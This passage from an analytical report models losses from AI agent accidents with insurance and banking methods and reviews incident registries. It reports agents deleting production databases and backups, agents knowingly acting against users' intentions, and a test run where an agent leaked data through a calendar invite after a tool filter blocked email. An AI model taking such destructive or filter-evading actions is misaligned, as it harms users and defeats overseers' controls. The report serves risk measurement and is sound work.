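A 40% fall in error rates is a reasonable central assumption for ordinary work. It is close to the 37% fall that the incident index implies if reporting had halved, and below the 53% fall in serious coding flags, which followed a release that was worse on some tests. With a 40% fall and central growth in use, incidents would roughly quadruple by 2030. A range of 10% to 60% covers most of the evidence, and even a 60% fall would only just keep incidents from rising.

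A company can replace this assumption with its own figure by counting destructive attempts per action before and after each model update, using the same instructions and a similar mix of tasks. It needs about 37 attempts in the pre-update sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a 57% fall, if both samples are the same size. At one attempt per 100,000 actions before the update, each sample would need about 3.7 million actions.

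## Frequency and severity models from insurance and banking

Multiplying averages gives an expected number of incidents but not the losses possible in a bad year. Insurers and banks estimate those losses with a frequency-severity model, which draws the number of incidents and the cost of each at random, many thousands of times. The method is easy to apply to agents, but its results for very large losses depend mostly on the tail exponent, which forecasters can estimate only roughly.

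### Simulating a year of losses

The simulation has five steps:

1. Draw the number of incidents in the year.
2. Draw a loss for each incident.
3. Add the losses to get the year's total.
4. Repeat for, say, a million simulated years.
5. Average the totals, then sort them to find the extreme percentiles. The 99.9th percentile is the 1,000th largest of the million totals, a loss that the company should exceed in only one year in 1,000.

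The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance for Data, Modeling, and Model Risk Management* (2014) describes how banks used the loss distribution approach. For each of its loss categories, a bank fitted one distribution to the number of losses and another to their size. It then combined the categories and took the 99.9th percentile of the total yearly loss.

The Poisson distribution is the usual model for the number of incidents in a year. If the average is 200, it puts the count between about 172 and 228 in 95% of years. Real counts often vary more, because the underlying rate changes from year to year. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with a second parameter, r, which raises the variance from μ to μ + μ²/r, where μ is the average. With the same average and r = 10, the count falls between roughly 90 and 350 in 95% of years.

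Modellers often use two curves for the size of losses. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, describes the many small and medium losses. A Pareto distribution describes the few large ones:

probability that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss the curve covers and α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is one tenth as likely. If α is 0.7, it is one fifth as likely, and if α is 1.3, it is one twentieth as likely.

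The generalised Pareto distribution is a more flexible version. It gives the probability that a loss already above a threshold u exceeds it by more than y:

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

β sets the scale, and ξ is 1/α. Extreme-value theory supports this choice, because for most common distributions the losses above a high enough threshold come close to this shape. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) combines it with a Poisson count to model extreme damage from cyber incidents.

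The choice of tail matters because curves that match a company's past losses can give very different odds of a much larger one. Suppose half of a company's losses exceed $20,000 and 1 in 100 exceeds $1 million. A lognormal curve and a Pareto curve that starts at $10,000 with α = 1 can both match these figures exactly. With 200 incidents a year, the Pareto curve predicts a loss above $1 billion about once every 500 years, and the lognormal curve predicts one about once every 80 million years.

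### An example with 200 incidents a year

Suppose a company has an average of 200 incidents a year, and each loss follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10,000 and shape parameter α. A simulation can turn a random number U between 0 and 1 into a loss as 10,000/U^(1/α). The results below come directly from the formula, without simulation.

| | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
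| Median loss per incident | $27,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 |
| Expected incidents above $1 million a year | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected incidents above $100 million a year | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Expected incidents above $1 billion a year | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.00006 |
| Largest loss in a typical year | $33 million | $2.9 million | $0.8 million |
| Largest loss in the worst year in 1,000 | $374 billion | $2 billion | $120 million |

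The median losses are similar, so the company could learn little from ordinary incidents about which column it was in. But the expected rate of catastrophic incidents is a thousand times higher in the left column, at one every 16 years, than in the right column, at one every 16,000 years.

The number of incidents has much less effect than α. Doubling the number of incidents doubles the expected number of catastrophic ones, while lowering α from 1.0 to 0.9 more than triples it. Replacing the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial hardly changes the chance of the worst losses. With α = 1, the chance of at least one loss above $1 billion in a year is about 0.2% under either distribution.

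### When the average loss is infinite

The table leaves out the average loss because it is infinite when α is 1 or below. Suppose losses are divided into tenfold bands, such as $10,000 to $100,000 and $100,000 to $1 million. If α is 1, each band contains a tenth as many incidents as the one below, but each incident costs ten times as much on average. Every band therefore adds the same amount to the expected yearly total, about $4.6 million in the example, and the total is infinite because there are infinitely many bands. If α is 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one below, so the total is also infinite. If α is 1.3, each band adds half as much as the one below, so the total is finite.

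No real loss is infinite, of course. A company cannot lose more than it owns, and an insurance policy pays only up to its limit. An infinite average in the model means that the true average depends on how large the largest possible loss is, which the record of ordinary incidents cannot show. Putting a cap on each loss makes the average finite:

| Cap on a single loss | Expected yearly total, α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.3 |
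|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $48 million | $16 million | $7.8 million |
| $1 billion | $206 million | $25 million | $8.5 million |
| $100 billion | $835 million | $34 million | $8.6 million |
| None | Infinite | Infinite | $8.7 million |

The cap hardly affects the expected total when α = 1.3. When α = 0.7, it largely determines the total, which is 17 times as high with a $100 billion cap as with a $10 million cap.

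The right cap depends on whose losses the forecast covers. A company worth $50 million can lose at most that much, but if its agent destroys $2 billion of customers' records, the customers bear most of the cost. A forecast for the whole economy therefore needs a much higher cap. Raising the cap above $1 billion raises the expected total loss but not the expected number of catastrophic incidents, because a cap limits the size of losses, not their frequency. This is a good reason to forecast the number of incidents above a loss threshold when the tail may be this heavy.

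An infinite average also makes past averages misleading. If α is 0.7, the average of 2,000 losses will typically be about 2.7 times the average of 200, because the larger sample is more likely to include an enormous loss. For the same reason, simulated averages never settle, however many years the computer simulates.

Insurers normally make risk cheaper by pooling it, but Trout and colleagues warn that pooling stops working when a single loss can outweigh all the others. If ten independent companies like the one in the example pool their losses, the largest loss in the worst year in 1,000 is 27 times the figure for one company when α is 0.7, 10 times when α is 1, and 5.9 times when α is 1.3. Pooling therefore reduces the reserve needed per company only when α is above 1.

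### Published tail exponents

Most published estimates of the tail exponent for cyber losses are below 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies that put it between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that losses from 2008 to 2020 generally had infinite means, regardless of business sector or type of risk, and suggests that this could make cyber risk hard to insure.

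Estimates for other losses are often close to 1:

| Type of loss | Tail exponent |
|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Some catastrophic wind losses | About 0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Marine losses of a French insurer | About 0.9 |
| Some fire losses handled by a Belgian reinsurance broker | About 1 |
| Most major damage losses, default values in a Swiss insurance test | 1 to 2 |

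*The wind figure comes from *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) and the others from *Infinite-mean models in risk management*.*

Banks' operational losses come from causes such as failed processes, staff errors and system faults, so they are the closest of these to agent accidents. Six of the eight business lines had exponents below 1, but only two were significantly below 1 at the 95% confidence level. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* reports that infinite-mean models fitted its examples better than finite-mean models, but adds that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model.

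With the cyber exponents, the company in the example should expect between 0.06 and 0.2 catastrophic incidents a year. That is probably too high for agent accidents, because many cyber losses come from attackers who are trying to cause damage, and these exponents usually describe only the largest losses. If the Pareto tail with α = 0.7 starts at $100,000 and only 5% of incidents cost more than that, the expected number falls to 0.016 a year, a quarter of the figure in the example. A forecaster who borrows an exponent therefore also needs to know where the tail starts and how many incidents reach it.

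Estimating an exponent α from a company's own records requires many large losses. The usual method, the Hill estimator, divides each of the k losses above a threshold u by u, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal. Its standard error is roughly α/√k. Fifty losses above $40,000 might give an estimate of 1, with a 95% range of about 0.72 to 1.28. If the company had 50 such losses a year, that range would correspond to between 0.0001 and 0.03 expected catastrophic incidents a year, a difference of almost 300-fold. This calculation also assumes that losses follow a Pareto curve even at sizes nobody has observed.

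### Why regulators withdrew banks' own models

Under rules called the advanced measurement approaches, regulators let banks use internal frequency and severity models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses. In the United States, a bank had to combine at least five years of its own loss data with outside data, expert scenarios and indicators of how well it controlled its risks. It had to hold enough capital to cover its yearly losses up to the 99.9th percentile.

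The Federal Reserve told banks to watch two of the method's assumptions. The first was that the distribution of loss sizes stayed the same over time, so the Federal Reserve expected banks to adjust old losses for inflation and, where possible, other changes. The second was that losses in each category were independent, so banks could combine losses with a common cause into a single event.

In March 2016, the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, proposed abolishing the approach. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) says that the models were inherently complex and that banks built them so differently that their results were not comparable. This added to the variability of risk-weighted assets, the total on which a bank's capital requirement depends, and eroded confidence in banks' reported capital ratios.

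The example shows how such differences could arise. The largest loss in the worst year in 1,000 is $2 billion with α = 1 and about $660 million with α = 1.1. Two banks with similar records could reach these figures by choosing different thresholds or curves. A bank would have an incentive to prefer the lower figure because it would need far less capital.

In December 2017, the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, announced the committee's decision to replace the internal models with a revised standardised approach (BIS, 2017). The committee's *Basel III* (2017) says that a key objective of the wider reforms was to reduce excessive variability, and that many people lost faith in banks' reported ratios during the financial crisis. The European Union no longer allows internal models for operational risk either, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA final report on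 amendments to ITS on internal model authorisations* (2025).

Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) disputed that a standard formula was better. They tested the proposed formula under hypothetical and realistic conditions and found that it responded poorly to changes in a bank's risk and could not be used to distinguish safer banks from riskier ones. Its capital figures also generally varied more between banks than those from models fitted to each bank's losses. If that is right, it undercuts one of the committee's main reasons for the change. But the study covers the 2016 proposal, and it doesn't address the complaint about complexity.

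ORX (2024), an industry association for operational risk, reports that banks may retire their old loss models under the new rules, but that many would rather adapt them for everyday risk management. A company that uses AI agents can likewise use a loss model to compare safeguards or decide how much insurance to buy, because a consistent error in the tail affects both options being compared. A regulator that let AI companies set their own safety margins with such models would probably run into the same problems as with banks, and AI companies have much shorter loss records.

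### Applying the model to agents

Nagaraj and Lee took their formula for average harm from bank loans, but they add up incidents with the banks' operational-loss method, because agents' harmful actions are rare, severe and lack a stable base rate. They also break down the severity in their formula:

severity = size of the damage × (1 − ψ), where ψ = probability of detecting it in time × probability of repairing it once detected

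If an action does $3 million of damage, staff notice in time in 80% of cases, and they can repair 90% of the cases they notice, then ψ is 0.72 and the severity is $840,000. This is the correct average loss, but it is below the $1 million threshold for a serious incident, so using it for every action would count none of them as serious, when 28% would cost the full $3 million. A simulation should therefore draw at random whether each incident is repaired, instead of reducing every loss by 72%.

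Their measure of an agent's reach includes permissions it doesn't normally use, such as the token's account-wide access in the PocketOS deletion.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer-service sessions of 12 steps each to test what happens when the factors rise together. In 3% of sessions, an attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cut the share of damage that staff could recover from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the reach by 2.5. The chance of at least one harmful action was therefore 91% in an attacked session, compared with about 5% in a normal one.

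Multiplying the averages of the three factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the actual average in the simulation was $1,775, more than twice as much. The 99.9th percentile was about $373,000, and 98% of the worst 1% of sessions involved an attack. Nagaraj and Lee chose these inputs for illustration, but the same arithmetic applies to any accidental condition that raises all three factors, such as an agent working at night with broad permissions and nobody watching.

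The simulation also shows that a single percentile can hide much larger losses beyond it. With no safeguards, the 99th percentile was about $17,000, but losses beyond it averaged about $166,000. Nagaraj and Lee set their limits on that average, called the expected shortfall, because it reflects how bad the worst cases are. For a Pareto tail with α of 1 or below, however, the expected shortfall is infinite, so a company would first have to cap the losses.

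**Pricing insurance.** Trout and colleagues turn the same kind of product into a premium:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Probability times exposure equals N × a × b if the insurer counts exposure in actions. Insurers usually use a customer's revenue or size as a proxy for exposure, but Trout and colleagues recommend measuring AI use directly, for example by the number of model calls. The system factor rewards good safeguards, and the sector factor reflects that the same mistake costs more in finance than in managing a shop's stock. The accumulation factor covers the chance that one fault affects many customers at once.

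Suppose an insurer covers the company in the example, pays up to $10 million per incident, and assumes α = 1. The expected payout is $15.8 million a year. Multiplying by invented factors of 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for working in finance and 1.2 for accumulation, then adding a 10% profit margin, gives a premium of $25 million. The premium would be $77 million with α = 0.7 and $13 million with α = 1.3.

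This sixfold range is much larger than the discounts that insurers give for good practice. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on safety engineers' findings. Without a limit on payouts, the range would be even wider, or the premium would be infinite. Insurers can offer cover despite this uncertainty by keeping limits low, which leaves the largest losses with the customer or the public.

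The formula can also count a safeguard twice. If an insurer tests an agent with its permission checks switched on, the measured failure rate already reflects them, and a further discount for those checks would make the premium too low. The system factor should cover only features that the test did not capture, such as how well the company keeps backups.

### When past losses go out of date

The main objection to these models is that past losses are weak evidence of future losses when the technology changes every few months. Trout and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing the rapid growth in agents' time horizons, and expect actuarial models based on past claims to lag behind. The American rule for banks required at least five years of loss data. An insurer applying it to agents in late 2026 would need records from 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

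Insurers also have few records of losses caused by agents. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that don't mention AI or include it in the price. A claim under such a policy may never identify an agent as the cause.

Even a complete record can give misleading forecasts when use and hazard are changing. Under the central assumptions from the previous section, use grows by a factor of 2.3 each year and the hazard falls by 40%. Pooling three years of records would then give a rate per action 2.3 times next year's rate, and averaging the three yearly counts would underestimate next year's count by almost half. Following the trend would correct both errors if it continued smoothly, but the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show that a new release can reverse it.

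Trout and colleagues reply that tests of the current system can substitute for loss history. A performance test runs an agent on realistic tasks and records how often each kind of failure occurs, which gives something like an actuarial table. The results describe the agent the customer uses, while an industry-wide table would average that agent with others that have different safeguards. An insurer can also repeat the test after each update instead of waiting for accidents.

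This reply is convincing for common failures, because an insurer can run a few thousand realistic tasks and learn how often an agent refunds the wrong amount. It is much weaker for rare failures, which a few thousand tasks will almost never produce. The results also need the same corrections as any other test.

Performance tests don't measure the cost of failures either. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating severity from incident records, including the costs of similar incidents that did not involve AI, and from red-teaming, which can reveal the worst an agent can do. Records of incidents without AI are a good source for familiar kinds of damage. Whether an agent or an employee deletes a customer database, the company's loss depends mainly on its business and its backups. These costs should change more slowly than the failure rates of models, so old records remain useful for estimating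 severity after they stop being useful for estimating frequency.

Red-teaming is a less reliable way to find the upper limit on losses than checking the agent's permissions. If testers get an agent to move $200,000 without authorization, the worst case is at least $200,000, but someone else might find a way to move more. If the agent's account cannot transfer more than $50,000 a day, the direct loss from a day's transfers cannot exceed that, whatever the model does.

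Experience in other fields gives the reply some support. Trout and colleagues note that insurers priced nuclear power accurately by the 1970s with very little data. But reactors change slowly, so cyber insurance is a closer comparison. Trout and colleagues report that the quarter of large American cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios (the share of premiums that goes on claims) consistently did more than 20% better than the market. They attribute this to choosing customers better and helping them with security. Luck explains some of the gap, because the comparison picks out the insurers with the best results.

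Even a good test goes out of date. An insurer that prices a year's cover on one test may end up insuring two or three later models it never tested. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to require new tests about every quarter, and to raise premiums or refuse renewal for customers who fail to fix the problems found.

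## How large the losses from agent accidents have been

Very few public accounts of agent accidents include the cost. The best-known cases are deletions and outages whose victims never published a figure, and only one well-documented loss exceeds $1 million. Forecasters can get a fair idea of the kinds of damage agents do from these accounts, but they have very little data for estimating q(x), the chance of a loss above a given size.

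### Registers of incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the most carefully documented list, with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record must quote a sentence from a source that the compilers retrieved themselves. The event must involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, which rules out deepfakes and most chatbot jailbreaks. The compilers merged 115 duplicates, so several articles about the same event count once. They also separate events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible.

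| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only the 92 failures without an attacker are accidents, and 38 of those involve agents of the kind discussed here. In 44 of the others, the system that acted did not use generative AI, and most of these systems were machines such as self-driving cars. In the remaining 10, the AI system did not take the action itself. Of the 38 failures, 34 harmed someone, but as with the incidents that Bouke audited, this high share mostly reflects which failures people publicise.

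METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent knowingly went against its user's intentions, so it excludes honest mistakes. Of the 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which reflects how much Anthropic publishes as well as how its agents behave. METR grades each case by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, not by the damage it caused. It also warns that companies may have kept much more severe incidents private.

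The AI Incident Database covers harm from all kinds of AI, so its entry numbers are not counts of agent accidents. For example, an incident of 30 July 2026 in its *AI agent systems* is entry 1627. The database also counts each incident equally, whatever the size of the loss. An unauthorised $31.43 purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent is one incident, and so is Replit's deletion of a company's production database.

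Security vendors also publish tallies, though they have products to sell. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) of the data-security company Cyera screened 7,246 incidents reported between September 2023 and May 2026 and counted 188 in which an AI system did damage without an attacker. They used Claude to sort the records, then reviewed them by hand. Their categories are loose. One of their examples is an exposure of customer records at Sears, which they attribute to a badly configured database. Their text gives 19 cases of financial harm and 65 of deletion, but their chart gives 10 and 69. Adversa AI, another security vendor, counts only cases in which coding agents destroyed data, and lists nine from June 2025 to July 2026.

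Many of these records come from news reports, which often contain mistakes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded, corrected 76, found 2 that conflicted with their sources, and could not confirm the other 7. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Most corrections concerned a number, a date or the name of a model. A wrong number doesn't affect the count of incidents, but it can change the recorded loss by a factor of ten.

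Wang and colleagues also tested whether current models would repeat these accidents by rebuilding 96 incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the cause named in the report. Agents using five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a set of tests that used the live database. Past accidents are therefore still a fair guide to the kinds of damage agents can do. The 18% to 33% is not an attempt rate for real use, because all of those runs contained the hazard.

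### Accidents of known size

Even when an accident is well known, people may disagree about whether the agent caused it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system in December 2025, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon blames an engineer's overly broad permissions and says any developer tool could have caused the same outage. The permissions explain why nothing blocked the deletion (b in the forecast), but not why the agent tried it (a).

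The length of an outage is a poor measure of the damage it does. The Kiro outage lasted 13 hours and, according to Amazon, affected a single cost-tracking service in one of its two regions in mainland China. Clubic's *Problème IA ou humain ?* contrasts it with a far more serious Amazon outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and took Snapchat and Perplexity offline.

Accounts of the PocketOS deletion differ on how much data the company permanently lost. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* and Tom's Hardware both report that Railway recovered the data. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the company could not fully recover the last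 few months. Some of the difference may come from when each account was written.

Most of the dollar figures are for computing bills. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), citing a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, describes an accounting agent at a financial-services company that failed to process a corrupted value and kept retrying with paid calls. The $50,000 doesn't include the cost of the live transactions the agent also disrupted. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on Claude for routine coding tasks.

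Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes two retail accidents in which an employee's mistaken instructions led the AI system to do the wrong thing. The article doesn't name the companies, and its account comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software.

| Accident | Recorded size | Did the victim recover the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator makes a purchase without approval (AI Incident Database) | $31.43 | Not reported |
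| Replit's agent deletes a production database, July 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | No cost published | The user said a rollback restored the data |
| Kiro deletes and rebuilds an Amazon system, December 2025 (The Decoder) | 13-hour outage | Amazon restored the service |
| Cursor deletes PocketOS's database, April 2026 (OECD) | 30-hour outage | Fully or partly, depending on the account |
| Accounting agent retries in a loop (Churchill) | About $50,000 in under an hour | Not reported |
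| Amazon overspends on Claude, reported August 2026 (Udinmwen) | $1.8 million over nearly five months | Not reported |
| Retailer's bot sends false refund and cancellation messages (Entrepreneur) | More than 18,000 customers in under six hours; no cost given | Not reported |
| AI system lists a flagship device at 85% off (Entrepreneur) | More than 700 orders in three hours; no cost given | Not reported |

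Amazon's bill is the only known cost in the table above the $1 million threshold for a serious incident, and it may not qualify. If agents kept spending beyond what anyone had approved, the bill came from a linked set of destructive actions, which counts as one serious incident. It was a budgeting failure if staff had authorised each task and nobody was watching the total.

The mistaken discount could also have exceeded $1 million if the company honoured 700 orders at 85% off and the device normally sold for more than about $1,680. None of the accounts mentions an injury.

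### How gaps in the record distort the tail

The missing cases affect any tail exponent that a forecaster fits to public losses. The company from the insurance example, with 200 incidents a year, a minimum loss of $10,000 and a true exponent of 1, should expect 0.002 catastrophic incidents a year.

**Small losses are less likely to be reported.** Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that in September 2026, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a man's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. The man was a technology reviewer, which probably helped the story become public. If the chance that a loss of size x becomes public is proportional to x^δ, reported losses have an exponent of α − δ instead of α. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to become public. Then δ is about 0.3, and the fitted exponent is 0.7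 instead of 1. Applying the fitted exponent to all 200 incidents gives 0.06 catastrophic incidents a year, about 30 times too many.

**Large losses stay private.** The financial company and both retailers in the table are unnamed, and two of METR's cases came from companies that would share them only anonymously. If no loss above $1 million became public, the Hill estimator applied to losses above $40,000 would give an exponent of about 1.15 instead of 1. The forecast would then be about 0.0003 catastrophic incidents a year, a sixth of the true figure.

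**Press attention varies.** The AI Incident Database holds 34 reports on a spying campaign that used Claude Code, 5 on the Replit deletion and 1 on the Operator purchase. Attention depends on novelty, so the tenth deleted database has to be more costly than the first to make the news. If the smallest loss that journalists cover rose from $10,000 to $100,000, the median reported loss would rise from $20,000 to $200,000 and the exponent would stay at 1, without any change in real losses. A rising median alone is therefore weak evidence that accidents are getting worse. Kumar and colleagues say they searched in English, so they have probably missed accidents that only the press in other languages covered.

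Incident registers may record the initial damage and not update it when victims recover. If victims eventually recover from four in five large losses, the recorded number of losses above any threshold will be five times too high. The exponent doesn't change if small and large losses are equally easy to recover. If larger companies keep better backups, the true tail is thinner than the fitted one.

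**Few entries have a dollar figure.** Kumar and colleagues did not analyze financial losses because too few sources reported them. Three of the eight accidents in the table have a known cost. Halamish and Tokarev also mention a $47,000 incident, so there are three known losses of at least that size. With $47,000 as the threshold, the Hill estimator gives a tail exponent of 0.54 with a standard error of 0.38. The 95% range runs from below zero, which is impossible for this exponent, to about 1.3.

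Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, and there is no evidence that they cancel out. A forecaster should therefore take a range of exponents from better-documented losses, such as banks' operational losses, and use the registers to see what kinds of damage occur.

### Grading severity without a price

Another approach is to grade the agent's actions instead of the losses they caused. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a seven-level scale based on whether someone could undo the action, whether it affected anyone besides the user, and whether it gave someone more access than before.

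| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful |
| L1 | Attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | Completed a reversible action that affected only the user |
| L3 | Completed an irreversible action that affected only the user |
| L4 | Affected another person, an outside address or something shared |
| L5 | Expanded access, for example by sharing a file or obtaining a token |
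| L6 | Completed two or more harmful actions of increasing severity |

A run gets the level of its worst action, unless a chain of actions raises it to L6. In the main test, a program assigned levels by looking up the properties of each tool. Three language models then graded 188 of the runs from plain descriptions, and their levels matched the program's exactly in 86% to 97% of cases. However, they graded every L6 chain as L4, because they used the worst single action and missed the escalation.

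Grading the runs by severity identified harm that counting successful attacks had missed. In one test, a filter that removed dangerous tools cut the success rate of planted instructions from 40% to 0%. But in one run the agent could no longer send email, so it leaked the information by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The success check looked only for an email and missed the leak, but the run was graded L4 on the severity scale.

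Owiredu-Ashley designed the scale for attacks, and the program decides which actions are harmful by comparing them with the attacker's goal. For accidents, a company would have to compare them with what the user authorised. The scale would then also help to measure the pass-through rate. Runs at L1 or above contain a destructive attempt, and runs at L2 or above contain an incident, so dividing the number of runs at L2 or above by the number at L1 or above gives the share of runs with an attempt that also had an incident.

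The scale's levels don't depend on the amount of damage. Amazon's $1.8 million bill would be an L3, since the money was spent and only Amazon lost it, while sharing one unimportant document with an outsider would be an L5. To estimate q(x), a forecaster still has to assign each level a probability of a large loss, as in this invented example.

| Level | Share of incidents | Chance of a loss above $1 million | Contribution to q($1 million) |
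|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| L3 | 25% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0025% |
| L4 | 12% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0120% |
| L5 and L6 | 3% | 1 in 100 | 0.0300% |

The total is 0.0445%, so about 1 incident in 2,250 would cause a loss above $1 million. If the company gave its agents broader permissions, and incidents at L5 and L6 rose from 3% to 6% while those at L2 fell to 57%, q($1 million) would rise by two thirds. The company would need about 750 graded incidents from before the change and 750 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift in levels. It should expect only about one loss above $1 million in those 1,500 incidents, far too few to reveal the change.

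### Large losses from ordinary software

No publicly reported agent accident has cost anywhere near $1 billion. Ordinary software has caused losses on that scale, including in two well-documented cases.

In the summer of 2012, the American stock-trading firm Knight Capital installed new trading software, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. On 1 August, old code on that server began sending unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. This would be a serious incident but not a catastrophic one.

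On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. A loss of that size would be well above the threshold for a catastrophic incident.

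The comparison is strongest for the size of the loss, which depends on how fast the software can do damage and how long people take to stop it. Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. The accounting agent spent at least $800 a minute for under an hour, and Amazon's bill grew by an average of about $12,000 a day for nearly five months. Whether a fixed rule or a language model chose the action makes little difference to the loss. An agent with Knight's trading authority and no spending limit could lose as much as Knight did.

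This evidence is much weaker on how often such losses occur. Knight and CrowdStrike are famous because their losses were so large, and nobody knows how many smaller automation failures happened for each of them. They show that such losses are possible, but they cannot be used to estimate q($1 billion). Few agents have comparable reach today, since much of their work is in software engineering, where people can often reverse a mistake. Agents also fail differently from fixed code. Knight's server repeated the same error until people stopped it, whereas an agent may notice a problem and stop, or look for a way around whatever is blocking it.

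The two cases still help in choosing the cap on a single loss. Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days, so one accident can cost a company nearly everything it owns. A cap for the whole economy would need to be at least $5.4 billion, because a single software update has probably already caused a loss that large.

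## When many agents fail together

The CrowdStrike outage began with one faulty update, and agents that share a model or a tool could fail together in a similar way. Most of the calculations so far assume that incidents are independent. If they aren't, the expected count stays the same, provided the average rate is right, but the chance of any incident, the chance of a very bad year and the size of the worst event all change.

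### What independence affects

Suppose a company expects an average of one incident a year. The table compares incidents that happen one at a time with incidents that happen in clusters, each with a single cause.

| Incidents per cluster | Clusters expected per year | Chance of at least one incident | Chance of ten or more incidents | Average number in a year that has any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 1 | 63% | 1 in 9 million | 1.6 |
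| 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% | About 100 |

With clusters of 100, the company would have no incidents in 99 years out of 100 and about 100 incidents in the remaining year. Someone who assumed that incidents were independent would overestimate the chance of any incident in a given year by a factor of 63 and treat a year with 100 incidents as impossible.

Clustering also makes a clean record much weaker evidence of a low incident rate. If incidents were independent and averaged one a year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.005%. If they came in clusters of 100 at the same average rate, the chance would be 90%. By the rule of three, ten clean years give a 95% upper bound of 0.3 clusters a year, which is 0.3 incidents a year if each cluster is a single incident but 30 if each contains 100. A rate measured over a quiet period is therefore likely to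 be too low.

Real incidents are probably a mixture of independent and clustered ones. If 90% of the expected incidents are independent and 10% come in clusters of 100, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 59%, close to the 63% for full independence. But there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cluster that year, which accounts for 92% of the variance in the yearly count.

Statisticians usually check for clustering by dividing the variance of the counts by their average, which gives about 1 for independent incidents at a steady rate. In the mixed example, the true ratio is 10.9, but the ratio calculated from the company's records would stay near 1 until the first cluster, which would take 1,000 years on average to occur. For rare clusters, forecasters learn more from what the agents have in common than from past counts.

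Without that information, Bouke's bounds are very wide. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of escaping its permitted scope. If they are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 63%. But it could be as low as 0.1%, if the agents all escape together or not at all, or as high as 100%, if no two ever escape together, which is hard to imagine in practice. Shared causes push the chance below 63%, so the independent figure is a reasonable upper estimate of the chance of at least one escape, but not of the number of agents involved.

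### What agents have in common

The most obvious common cause is a shared model. Trout and colleagues report that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one provider's models could quickly reach every application built on them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many people found it sycophantic. That change affected how the model talked, but an update that made agents more careless could spread just as fast.

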